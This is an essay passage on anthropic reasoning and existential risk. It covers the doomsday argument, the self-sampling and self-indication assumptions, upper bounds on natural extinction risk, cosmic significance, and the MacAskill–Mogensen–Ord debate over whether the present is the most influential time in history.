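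Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and the two seem equally likely at first. You were born after about 117 billion others. The chance that a random person has exactly your place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion if the total is smaller, and 1 in 200 trillion if it is larger. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 in favour of the smaller total, so the probability of that total rises from 50 to 99.9 percent. If the total is 200 billion, the remaining 83 billion people would be born within about 600 years at the present birth rate.

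The number of past births barely matters here. The Bayes factor would still be 1,000 if the number were 66 billion instead of 117 billion, because both figures are below 200 billion. The prior probability matters more. Bostrom starts with a 5 percent probability for the smaller total and ends with 98 percent. Someone who started at one in a million would end at only one in a thousand. Leslie stressed that the argument makes a near end more likely than we thought, but does not show that the end is near.

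Considering only two possible totals of human births also makes the result look more definite than it is. In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz instead gives every total up to 10¹⁰⁰ the same prior probability. Once we account for our place in the order of births, a total of exactly 200 billion is still 1,000 times as likely as one of exactly 200 trillion. But there are vastly more large totals than small ones, so the chance that the total will be less than ten times the births so far is about 1 percent.

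This optimism comes from the prior, which puts 90 percent of the probability on totals above 10⁹⁹. If we instead give each order of magnitude the same prior probability, the chance that the total will be more than m times the births so far is 1/m, which is Gott's rule applied to births. The same argument can support a very long future or a fairly short one, depending on the prior, and we can't tell from the evidence which prior to use. Schwarz also points out that we know far more than our place in the order of births. For example, if a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, we expect more bacteria to come, however few there have been so far.

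The argument implies that we can learn physical facts by counting our ancestors, which is very hard to believe. In Schwarz's example, a device will destroy humanity if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and will secure millions of years of survival on many planets if it is odd. The self-sampling assumption makes it almost certain that the digit is even, since otherwise we would be among the very first humans. In a similar case from Olum, a nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. If people firmly resolve to colonise space should the star explode, the argument implies that it probably won't, or even that it did not explode years ago.

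### How likely were you to exist?

Olum thinks the calculation leaves out how likely you were to exist at all. The self-indication assumption accounts for this by favouring hypotheses with more observers. A history with 200 trillion people contains 1,000 times as many people you might have been as one with 200 billion. The table shows the odds of the smaller total against the larger at each stage.

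| Stage | Self-sampling alone | With self-indication added |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| After learning that you exist | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| After learning your place in the order of births | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The two effects cancel exactly, whatever totals we compare, so the probability of an early end returns to what we estimated from the evidence about actual dangers.

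Whether the extra step is legitimate depends on whether your existence was guaranteed or a matter of chance. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If she picked everyone at random from a huge pool of volunteers, being picked is strong evidence for tails. Your low room number is equally strong evidence for heads, so the two outcomes remain equally likely. If she had promised you a place however the coin landed, being in a room is not evidence for either outcome, and your low room number makes heads 99 percent likely. Olum argues that existence is like the random draw, because nothing guaranteed that any of us would be born. He adds that the experimenter could not have made her promise to all 1,000 people, since only ten of them would have a place if the coin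 landed heads.

Bostrom objects that the self-indication assumption has an implausible consequence. Suppose physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the last two candidate theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Olum would accept this conclusion if the two theories were equally plausible to begin with. He adds that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the advantage of the theory with more observers.

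Both replies are uncomfortable, but the doomsday argument has a similar problem. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) calls it a presumptuous philosopher in reverse, because it makes people extremely confident that distant observers do not exist, again without looking for them.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, claims to avoid the dispute. In his version, the self-indication assumption, which favours more observers, affects the estimated number in the universe but not in our own civilisation, so the forecast is the same with or without it. He puts the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over a century. Gott's rule gives about the same annual risk if we divide one year's births by a past total of 66 billion. Our species almost certainly has not faced a risk this high for long, since the chance of surviving it for even 10,000 years is about 1 in 500 million.

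More recently, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) defend the doomsday argument from basic probability theory in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They calculate the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists and is the one, out of everyone who ever lives, whose evidence we are analysing. Your memories include roughly when you were born, so a longer human future does not create more chances for you to exist. But if N people live in total, the chance of selecting you is 1/N, which favours small totals, as the doomsday argument does.

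The effect would vanish without the selection step. Brewer and colleagues keep the step because leaving it out brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem. In one of their examples, a prisoner who had never seen the sky could then be 99.9 percent sure, merely from existing, that life arises on more than one in every thousand suitable planets. They accept that their method will mislead some people, such as a person born in Monaco who knows nothing about the sizes of countries and might conclude that Monaco probably has more people than the United States. They answer that any statistical method misleads the few who happen to receive unusual data, which is true, but we are among those few if humanity has a long future.

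Brewer and colleagues call the 1/N factor "relatively modest" because good evidence about the future can outweigh it. But in the example with two totals, it shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000, and little of our evidence about humanity's future is that strong.

### A random member of what?

Another difficulty with the self-sampling assumption is deciding who belongs to the reference class. Olum changes the coin toss so that heads produces ten humans and tails produces the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you were unlikely to be human under tails, so heads is 99 percent likely. If they do not, heads and tails remain equally likely. The answer depends on whether chimpanzees count as observers, even though you already know you are human.

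Leslie thought people could choose the class to suit their question. Someone interested in the future of two-armed humans should count only those, and someone who regards three-armed descendants as human may count them too. This makes the argument less alarming, because a class can end without anybody dying. If our descendants changed so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, the species would have few members, as forecast, without any catastrophe.

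Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Each class has its own eventual total and number of members so far, and a broader class, such as the genus *Homo*, gets a longer forecast, so forecasts for different classes can all be consistent. This does not remove Olum's difficulty, because their rule seems to include the chimpanzees whenever the question is how many animals the coin produced.

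The reference class might even include observers on other planets. According to Olum, Bostrom reasons that if the universe contains many civilisations and some last much longer than others, most observers live in the long-lived ones. We should then expect to be in one of those, which cancels the doomsday argument. Our prospects would then depend on whether aliens exist, even if they are too far away ever to affect us.

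These assumptions are still in dispute. One defensible rule multiplies the odds of a short future by 1,000, and another leaves them unchanged. Until we have a better reason to choose between them, forecasts of human extinction should rest on evidence about actual dangers.

### What survival shows about natural risks

The length of the human past does provide solid evidence about one group of dangers. Asteroids, volcanic eruptions and other natural hazards threatened our ancestors too, and our ancestors survived them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that natural causes have the same small chance μ of ending the species each year. The probability of surviving t years is then

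e^(−μt).

If the yearly risk of extinction, μ, were high, we would have been very unlikely to survive this long. Our chance of surviving the past t years would have been 1 in 10 if μ were 2.3/t, and one in a million if μ were 13.8/t. We can therefore doubt that the yearly risk is above 2.3/t and practically rule out that it is above 13.8/t.

| Length of survival | Survival has a 1 in 10 chance if the yearly risk is | Survival has a one in a million chance if the yearly risk is |
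|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (older estimate for *Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (Jebel Irhoud fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower. The method needs no assumption about how many people will live in the future.

The limits in the table could still be biased by an observation selection effect. If a species needs 200,000 years to produce people who can study their own past, those people will always find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. In the simplest, the ability to make scientific observations arises through a single chance event. Even if that event would take billions of years on average, the limits rise by less than a factor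 of two. The increase is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that produced observers would have done so quickly, before a disaster struck, and those observers would see a short past. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the typical observer would appear after only about 1,000 years. Our past of about 300,000 years is therefore evidence against such a high extinction rate.

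The bias becomes severe only if observers need a nearly fixed amount of time to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because some African communities had art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread elsewhere. Their case is a little weaker than they suggest, because an unstable climate probably prevented farming until the Holocene, in which case writing could hardly have come much earlier in the last ice age. But even if the species needed a fixed 295,000 years to start writing, it did not need to survive the 5,300 years since then to produce people who write. Its survival through those years is enough to make a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 2,300 doubtful.

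Other species provide a check that does not depend on human survival. The highest extinction rate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, well within their limits for *Homo sapiens*. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen more often than the limits allow for human extinction, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate, but most probably do not threaten the whole species. People in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the last 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago.

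The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished. Our ancestors did not have nuclear weapons, so their survival is no evidence about nuclear war or the other new technologies that *Extinction of the human species* lists as threats. Applying the same formula to the roughly 80 years since the first atomic bomb casts doubt only on yearly risks above about 3 percent. Modern conditions can also make a natural danger worse, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local.

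John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Using those odds, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined. They conclude that human-made dangers are probably greater than natural ones, but they say this comparison is much more speculative than the limits.

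The limits are most useful for deciding which dangers deserve attention. At the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, natural causes would have about a 6 percent chance of ending humanity in the next 5,300 years. The longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers this to 0.6 percent. Natural disasters are therefore very unlikely to end recorded history before it reaches twice its present length.

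## What would it mean for the present era to be significant?

Even if recorded history doubles in length, it will be very brief compared with the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang. Many people have concluded that a species this short-lived cannot matter. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal wrote that the shortness of his life, "swallowed up in an eternity before and after", terrified him. The young Bertrand Russell called human life "brief and powerless".

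### Does brevity make us unimportant?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel examined this conclusion in "The Absurd" (1971). He argued that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, as people often say, then nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will no longer matter. He also argued that living longer would not make life less absurd, because a life that is absurd at seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever. Nagel did think life is absurd, but because we cannot help taking our lives seriously and yet can always step back and doubt whatever we are serious about. This would be true even if the universe were small and young.

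Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had been more cheerful in 1925. Russell, in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), quotes his remark that the stars "may be large, but they cannot think or love", and that these abilities impressed him far more than size. "I take no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone," Ramsey added. He also thought that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that a blank future did not make the present less valuable.

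Ramsey also said that the end of the world was worth almost nothing "at compound discount", which is harder to accept. A discount of a few percent a year makes any event far enough in the future negligible, however terrible. Three years later, in his work on saving, Ramsey himself called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones.

Ramsey's comparison shows that size and value are different. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, argues that value and importance are different too. A pain is equally bad in a cupboard and in an infinite universe, but how much attention it deserves depends on what else is happening. An accident that fills pages of a town's newspaper may get a footnote in a history of the county and no mention in a history of the country. Kahane argues that the accident loses importance because the wider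 history contains other things that matter. He argues that humanity need not lose importance in the same way when we consider the whole universe, contrary to what people assume, because most of the universe is empty.

Our importance therefore depends on whether anyone else is out there. In the simplest case, where value just adds up, we can write v for the value of human history and w for the value of everything else. Humanity's share of the total is then

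v / (v + w).

If nothing else has value, w is zero and the share is 1, whether our species lasts 300,000 years or 300 million. If there are a million other civilisations as valuable as ours, the share is about one in a million. Other animals on Earth complicate this, but Kahane thinks humans have a special value among them. The dispute over hard steps is largely about how rare intelligent life is, so it bears on our importance.

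Kahane adds that brevity could even make us more valuable, as rarity makes an antique statue more valuable. This seems doubtful, since agony is no worse for being unique, but the argument doesn't depend on this claim.

Being alone in the universe could make humanity as a whole important, from the first humans to the last, without making our own century important. Kahane thinks almost all individuals are insignificant because there are billions of others, and the same reasoning applies to a single era. If people continue to be born at today's rate for another million years, the 100 billion births since writing began will be less than 0.1 percent of the total.

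### Objections to Kahane

Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, thinks Kahane has misunderstood what troubles people. Writers who feel insignificant describe the size and age of the universe and never mention competition from aliens. Hughes says he feels no better, and if anything worse, when he imagines that the universe is otherwise lifeless. He thinks people are troubled by their lack of power. Things can be significant as causes without having any value. For example, a mass of warm air is significant in forming a hurricane, even if the hurricane harms nobody. Hughes suspects that we would no longer feel insignificant if we could steer distant stars to suit our purposes.

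In a later paper, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane imagines a device that changes the orbits of lifeless planets in faraway galaxies. It would give us enormous power, but we would have no reason to move the planets one way or another, and using it would soon feel pointless. This is a good answer to the claim that power alone makes us important, and Hughes agrees that power is worth having only for what it achieves. Hughes may still be right about why the night sky upsets people.

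The philosopher David Benatar objects that nothing we do has a significant effect beyond the Earth. Kahane answers that a part can change the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. If a pleasant life ends in extreme suffering, the life as a whole is much worse, although the suffering cannot change the earlier years. An era could likewise be important for what happens in it, even if it has no effect on other eras.

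Benatar also points out that something can have the most value without having much. A bowhead whale may live for two centuries, but even if no animal anywhere lived longer, that would not be long by cosmic standards. Kahane replies that importance is always relative, so the only valuable thing in the universe is the most important thing in it, however modest its value. The reply is consistent, but it implies that a lone slug in an otherwise lifeless universe would be as important as anything can be. Kahane's measure shows who has the largest share of what matters, but someone deciding how much effort to put into protecting humanity also needs to know how much is at stake.

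### Five senses of significance

Part of the trouble is that "significant" can mean several things, and a short history is evidence for only some of them.

| Sense | Example | Is a short history evidence for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A chance pattern of pebbles on a beach | Yes, for the past |
| Valuable in itself | A happy afternoon that leaves no trace | Neither for nor against |
| Changing quickly | A month in which fashions come and go | Yes, for recorded history as a whole |
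| Having large effects on what follows | The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs | Neither, without a forecast of the future |
| Offering unusually good opportunities | A year when a cheap new vaccine becomes available | Some evidence each way |

Writing has existed for only a tiny fraction of the Earth's history so far, but that fraction may grow. If people keep writing until complex life ends a billion years from now, written history will cover nearly a fifth of the Earth's existence up to that point.

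People took 5,300 years to go from recording counts of jars on clay to launching spacecraft. Technology had changed far more slowly during the nearly 300,000 years before that. This contrast is evidence that change has been rapid during recorded history, but it does not show whether change is faster this century than it was in other parts of that history.

A short past does not show that the future will be long, so we cannot infer from it that nearly everyone is still to be born and that we therefore have great influence. If we accept Gott's rule, a short past suggests a short future. Coming early is also a smaller advantage than it seems. Everyone else is born after the first person, and half of them are born after the person in the middle, so the first person can affect only twice as many people.

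Organised science is only a few centuries old, so we may have the opportunity to make many easy discoveries. For the same reason, we probably know less than our successors will about how to use them.

### What Parfit claimed

The philosopher Derek Parfit combined several of these senses. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he predicted that no period of human history would matter more than the next few centuries, and gave this as a reason to think that the most important part of our moral theory concerns future generations. In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He explained that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. He thought that if they acted wisely, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy.

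In a talk at Oxford in 2015, Parfit added that there were probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe, since only we could found a civilisation that spread across the galaxy and lasted for billions of years.

Parfit's central claim is that what people do in the next few centuries may decide whether humanity has a long future. Rapid change is a reason to expect their actions to have such large effects, and those effects would matter more if we are alone in the universe. MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit asserted this in his books without arguing for it. Parfit gave one brief argument in the talk, which was that people will be less vulnerable to disasters such as asteroid strikes once they have settled on other planets.

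### Influential and pivotal times

MacAskill replaced "important" with a narrower term, *influentialness*. A time's influentialness is the expected good that someone can do then by spending one unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Expected good is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The definition concerns what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics would count as highly influential even if they said nothing.

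Influentialness also depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the future of humanity but has no means of knowing it. Suppose this person has to lead a band into one of two valleys, and one choice will lead to a future worth a million units more than the other, but nobody at the time could find out which. However much effort the hunter-gatherer puts into the decision, the chance of choosing correctly is 50 percent. Someone who knew enough to be right 60 percent of the time would have an expected gain of 100,000 units over tossing a coin.

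MacAskill calls the hunter-gatherer's time *pivotal* but not influential, meaning that it had large effects on what followed but people then did not have a good chance to steer those effects. The officials who made the first tablets in Uruk may also have lived at a pivotal time, although people elsewhere later invented writing independently. The Uruk officials were presumably trying to keep track of grain, and could not have aimed at the later consequences.

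Two people alive at the same time can also differ in influence. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic, who lacks the opportunities that a wealthy donor has. Strictly, then, the measure applies to a particular person at a particular time.

### Spending now or investing

MacAskill measures good per unit of resources because he wants to advise people who have a fixed sum to give. They need to know when each dollar will do the most good, whereas the total good done in an era might be higher simply because people had more money then.

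The case for waiting rests on compound growth. A sum that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows in 200 years by a factor of

1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000.

If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a delay of 200 years takes up one part in 5 million of that future. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live should therefore wait, unless a dollar spent now does at least 17,000 times as much good as a dollar spent in 200 years.

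That figure depends on what the money is for. Medicines don't necessarily become more expensive as the world gets richer, but a donor who wants to influence laws or public opinion has to compete with other people whose wealth is also growing. MacAskill therefore also calculates the fund's share of the world economy. If the fund grows one percentage point faster than the economy, its share becomes about seven times as large in 200 years, which is a much smaller advantage.

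Several things could defeat the plan. A government might seize the fund, or its later managers might have different values. Humanity might die out, or reach a lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions can persist indefinitely, so that money could no longer change much. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that any of these things happens, the fund has only a 1.8 percent chance of lasting 200 years and still being useful. Its expected growth falls from 17,000-fold to about 300-fold. Measured as a share of the economy, even a 1 percent annual risk cancels the entire gain.

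The opportunity might also close. A small sum that could stop a disease from spreading will be of little use once the disease has spread. Influentialness should capture this kind of case, because the donor would still have the money but could do less good with it.

Philip Trammell, who studies the best timing for philanthropy, has a model that keeps these factors apart. If a donor spends an amount x, the good done is proportional to

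h × x^(1−η).

Here h is the influentialness of the time, and η, between 0 and 1 in this version, measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If η is 0.5, the good done increases with the square root of spending, so 17,000 times as much money does only about 130 times as much good. Spending the whole sum now would be better than spending it all in 200 years if the present were more than 130 times as influential as that later time. The model includes the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in separately, by discounting the future.

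MacAskill does not recommend waiting forever, because each generation that waits has less future left to improve, and the growth of knowledge that makes waiting worthwhile will eventually slow.

### Is there a clear line between spending and investing?

MacAskill has to exclude investment from the definition, because otherwise earlier people would nearly always count as more influential. They could do whatever later people can do by saving money and passing it on. But Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that the line between investment and spending is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Yet he treats the chance people in 1600 had to change the values of their time, for example through religious institutions, as a possible way of being influential, which implies that it counts as spending. It is not obvious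 why recruiting altruists should be investment if changing values is spending.

MacAskill's argument is for people who think the distant future matters most. If we adopted the natural solution and defined an investment as any use of resources that aims to benefit the distant future, everything these people do to protect that future, such as preventing human extinction, would be an investment. They would have no choice between spending and investing, and no time could be influential because of its effects on the distant future.

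An alternative test is whether people can later redirect the resources. Money in a fund and newly recruited altruists would count as investments, because their purpose can change as people learn more. A vaccine or a ban on torture would count as spending. This test fits MacAskill's aim of passing decisions on to better-informed people, but some cases would remain borderline, such as a new religion whose followers might reinterpret its teachings.

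Mogensen finds two further ambiguities. MacAskill says we should judge expected good by our own probabilities, but he also says that people in 1600 had little influence because they knew so little. The two statements are compatible if we use people's own beliefs to predict what they would have done had they tried to do the most good, and our beliefs to judge how well it would have turned out.

The other ambiguity affects the advice to donors. Suppose a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600, whether spent or invested, and does 100 units today either way. Influentialness has risen a hundredfold, but today's donors have no reason to prefer either option. To choose, they need to know how much more good one does than the other, which they can't learn from the trend in influentialness alone.

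Finally, MacAskill's version of the hinge claim, unlike Parfit's, states that people alive today are among the very most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. Anyone who knew this would also know that humanity would survive, and would have no reason to worry about its extinction in the near future. Parfit, however, thought the present decisive because our survival is uncertain. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, which allows that humanity may die out soon. This change also makes the hinge claim much less improbable before any evidence is considered.

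## How probable is it, before looking at the evidence, that we live at the most influential time?

MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the most influential time is so improbable before looking at the evidence that the available evidence cannot make it likely. He first argued this in an online essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Other researchers replied there at length, and he then revised the argument for a book chapter.

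### The base-rate argument

MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, which the doomsday argument also relies on. Someone who knows only that they are one of Scotland's 5.4 million inhabitants should put their chance of being among its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. In the same way, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people ever is a million divided by the number of people who will ever live.

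To estimate that number, MacAskill supposes that the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, with only a billion people in each century. That makes 10¹⁶ people. If our descendants also settled 0.1 percent of the 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total would be 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. The prior is then

10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸,

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in 100 million, roughly the chance of winning a lottery.

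To get from one in 100 million to one in 10, we would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. By convention, a factor of 100 is "decisive". A medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, so it would take 15 such trials, all independent and with the same result, to reach 10 million. Starting from one in a million trillion, it would take 36. The arguments that we live at the most influential time are informal, mostly concern future events and have had few outside critics. MacAskill sees no reason to give them much more weight than a single good trial.

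A low prior does not settle the matter, because very large Bayes factors are common in everyday life. Someone who checks the winning lottery numbers and finds their own should believe they have probably won, although the prior was one in 100 million. MacAskill accepts this, so he separately objects that the hinge claim is "fishy".

### Why MacAskill calls the claim fishy

If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the order you see had a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸. If the order looks random, you should still believe that you saw it correctly, because no other explanation makes that particular order more likely.

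Now suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit. A shuffle is as likely to produce this order as any other, but an unshuffled pack is a good rival explanation. Even if you had thought only one pack in a million goes unshuffled, the odds are now about 10⁶² to 1 that this pack was not shuffled.

We may seem to live at the most influential time only because we have reasoned badly. MacAskill gives several reasons to suspect this. Present events are more vivid to us than past or future ones. People who, like him, want more effort to go into preventing human extinction may be too quick to accept that the danger is high. People have also overestimated the dangers of new technologies before, including trains and bicycles.

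In 2019 he guessed that people living at an ordinary time would have a 1 percent chance of finding strong-looking evidence that their time was the hinge, while people at the real hinge would certainly find some. Such evidence therefore has a Bayes factor of 100 and would raise his prior at the time, 1 in 100,000, to only about 1 in 1,000.

This is a good reason for caution with any prior, but how much it matters depends on which one we start from. If we started from 1 percent instead, the same evidence would raise the probability to 50 percent.

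### If humanity may die out soon

Mogensen argues that MacAskill's prior is so low because it takes a vast future for granted. We do not know the number of future people, N, so we have to average over the possibilities. The chance of being the most influential of N people is 1/N, so the correct prior is the expected value of 1/N:

E(1/N) = Σ Pr(N = n) × 1/n.

The probability should be worked out for each possible number of people and then averaged, with each number weighted by how likely it is. Dividing 1 by the expected number of people gives a very different answer. Suppose you go to a party that is equally likely to have 2 guests or 2 million, including you. Your chance of being the guest the host likes best is about 25 percent, because you have an even chance of being at the small party, where you have only one rival. The expected number of guests is about a million, so dividing 1 by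 it would put your chance at about one in a million.

Mogensen's own example is a 10 percent chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, a random person alive today has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. Multiplying by the 10 percent gives 1 in 77,000. If the other 90 percent of the probability goes to a future with a trillion trillion people, it adds practically nothing, because the chance in that future is one in a million trillion. The prior is thus about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than it would be if that future were certain.

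Raising the probability from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 would still take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600. But most of the remaining improbability is about which people are influential, not when they live, since only 1 in 7,700 people alive today can be among the top million. If we compare generations instead of individuals, a 10 percent chance that ours is the last gives it at least a 10 percent chance of being the most influential from now on, because no later generation would exist.

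William Kiely had made a similar point about centuries in the comments on the 2019 essay. Suppose each century has the same chance p of ending in extinction, and that all the centuries humanity lives through from now on are equally likely to be the most influential. The prior for the current one is then

p / (1 − p) × ln(1/p).

If p is 1 percent, the expected value of 1/N, where N is the number of centuries, is 4.65 percent. Dividing 1 by the expected number of centuries, 100, would give only 1 percent. A reader of Mogensen's reply, also using the expected value of 1/N, put the prior probability that this century is the most influential at just under 1 percent.

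MacAskill conceded to Kiely that he had averaged in the wrong way. He turned to a narrower claim, that we live at the most influential time *and* have an enormous future ahead of us. He chose it because people who care about the long-run future can do far more good if there is one. The prior for this combined claim is still tiny. In Mogensen's example, it is 90 percent of one in a million trillion.

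Kiely answered that the future may be short because people missed an opportunity to prevent extinction. Those people would have had great influence even though they wasted it, and MacAskill's own definition of influentialness counts missed opportunities. Assuming a large future leaves out these cases.

Counting people in the past does not help MacAskill either. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so counting them makes the prior for being among the million most influential at most 1 in 100,000, even if humanity ends tomorrow. Mogensen replies that donors cannot send money to the past, so only a comparison with the future matters to them. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, so he can hardly use past people as a reason to doubt that we live at the most influential time.

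Part of MacAskill's argument still holds. If humanity will last a billion years and spread through the galaxy, anyone who says that we are among the million most influential people ever needs to explain why our position is so unusual. The obvious explanation is that we come before nearly everyone else.

### Ord's prior for early times

Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, defended this explanation in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He thinks it is a mistake to choose a somewhat arbitrary end point for history and spread the probability evenly up to it. Some events that would make a time decisive, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once. An early one rules out later ones, so the prior should fall over time.

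To illustrate how, Ord used Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening in every century, but we have no idea what the chance is, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. If the event has not happened in n centuries, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1 / (n + 2).

The probability that the event happens in the next century is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one century without it, and so on. Ord took *Homo sapiens* to be 2,000 centuries old, which gives about 1 in 2,000. A variant he prefers gives 1 in 4,000. He also thinks we should measure time in human lives instead of years. By his figures, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the prior rises to 5 percent, or 2.5 percent in the variant he prefers.

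MacAskill objected that the answer depends heavily on when we start counting, as the table shows for the simpler version of the rule.

| Start of the count | Centuries so far | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Writing | 53 | 1 in 55 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 3,000 | 1 in 3,002 |
| Genus *Homo* | 20,000 | 1 in 20,002 |

Ord replied that the problem is smaller if we count people, because populations were so low for so long. He is right about the early starting dates. Most people so far were born after the invention of writing, so it makes little difference whether we start there or with the first humans. Starting with industry would still make a large difference.

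MacAskill also pointed out that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give themselves a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. If there were only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4,

although one of them must be. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known. He would use it for events that can happen only once and may never happen, and for those the chances do not need to add up to 1.

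The most damaging objection to Ord's rule is that it implies the decisive event should almost certainly have happened already. The chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without it is 1 in 2,001. Ord admitted that this counts against his prior but did not think it was enough to rule the prior out. MacAskill suggested that so many centuries without the event should make us think the chance per century is very low. Ord agreed that allowing for this could reduce or remove the effect he had described.

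The 5 percent figure is therefore unreliable, but Ord's general point is right. MacAskill agrees that earlier generations deserve more weight, though the two disagree about how much. Another participant, who assumed a big future and averaged over several simple patterns, estimated a probability of more than 50 percent that the most influential moment is in the past and about 2 percent that it is in the next ten centuries.

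Someone else argued that if humanity will last a billion years and every period is equally likely to contain a given milestone, it is very surprising that people reached the Moon within their first million years. Another participant objected that this confuses when something first happens with when it happens most. The first year in which anyone is called Steve probably comes early in the history of the name, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. The claim that we live at the most influential time is about when influence is greatest, but it is also about when something first happens if a decisive event can happen only once.

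### A fixed chance per century

A simpler model avoids the dispute over Laplace's rule. Suppose that in every century there is a 1 percent chance that something settles the long-run future for good, provided nothing has done so already. If nothing has, the chance that it happens this century is 1 percent, however many people live afterwards.

The population-based prior seems to contradict this. Suppose that, no matter how its future is settled, humanity lasts for 10 million centuries with the same number of people in each. Only one century can be decisive, so a random person has a 1 in 10 million chance of living in it.

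Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. With a 1 percent chance per century, the decisive century is on average the hundredth. A random person therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of living in the decisive century or before it. We know that we are among these people, because by assumption the future was still open when this century began. Taking this into account gives

(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ (1 / 100,000) = 1 / 100.

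If humanity lasted 1,000 times longer, both fractions on the left would be 1,000 times smaller and the answer would still be 1 percent.

The two priors differ because of a single assumption. MacAskill's prior treats all people as equally likely to be among the most influential, even after we learn when they live. The fixed-chance model assumes that one event can permanently settle the future, so nobody born later can have the same influence. If no decision can be final, later people keep getting new chances, and living early gives us much less of an advantage.

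The 1 percent chance per century in this example is an assumption, and it cannot have applied throughout our past, because the chance of getting through the 3,000 centuries since the first *Homo sapiens* without the event would be less than one in a trillion. The chance of getting through the 53 centuries of recorded history would be 59 percent, so a risk this high could have begun with writing, or more recently. If the event might be extinction, the number of future people also depends on when it happens, so the doomsday argument and the dispute over whether to accept it are relevant here too.

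Even if this century does settle the future, it may be pivotal without being influential, like the time of MacAskill's hunter-gatherer.

### How surprising is it to be early?

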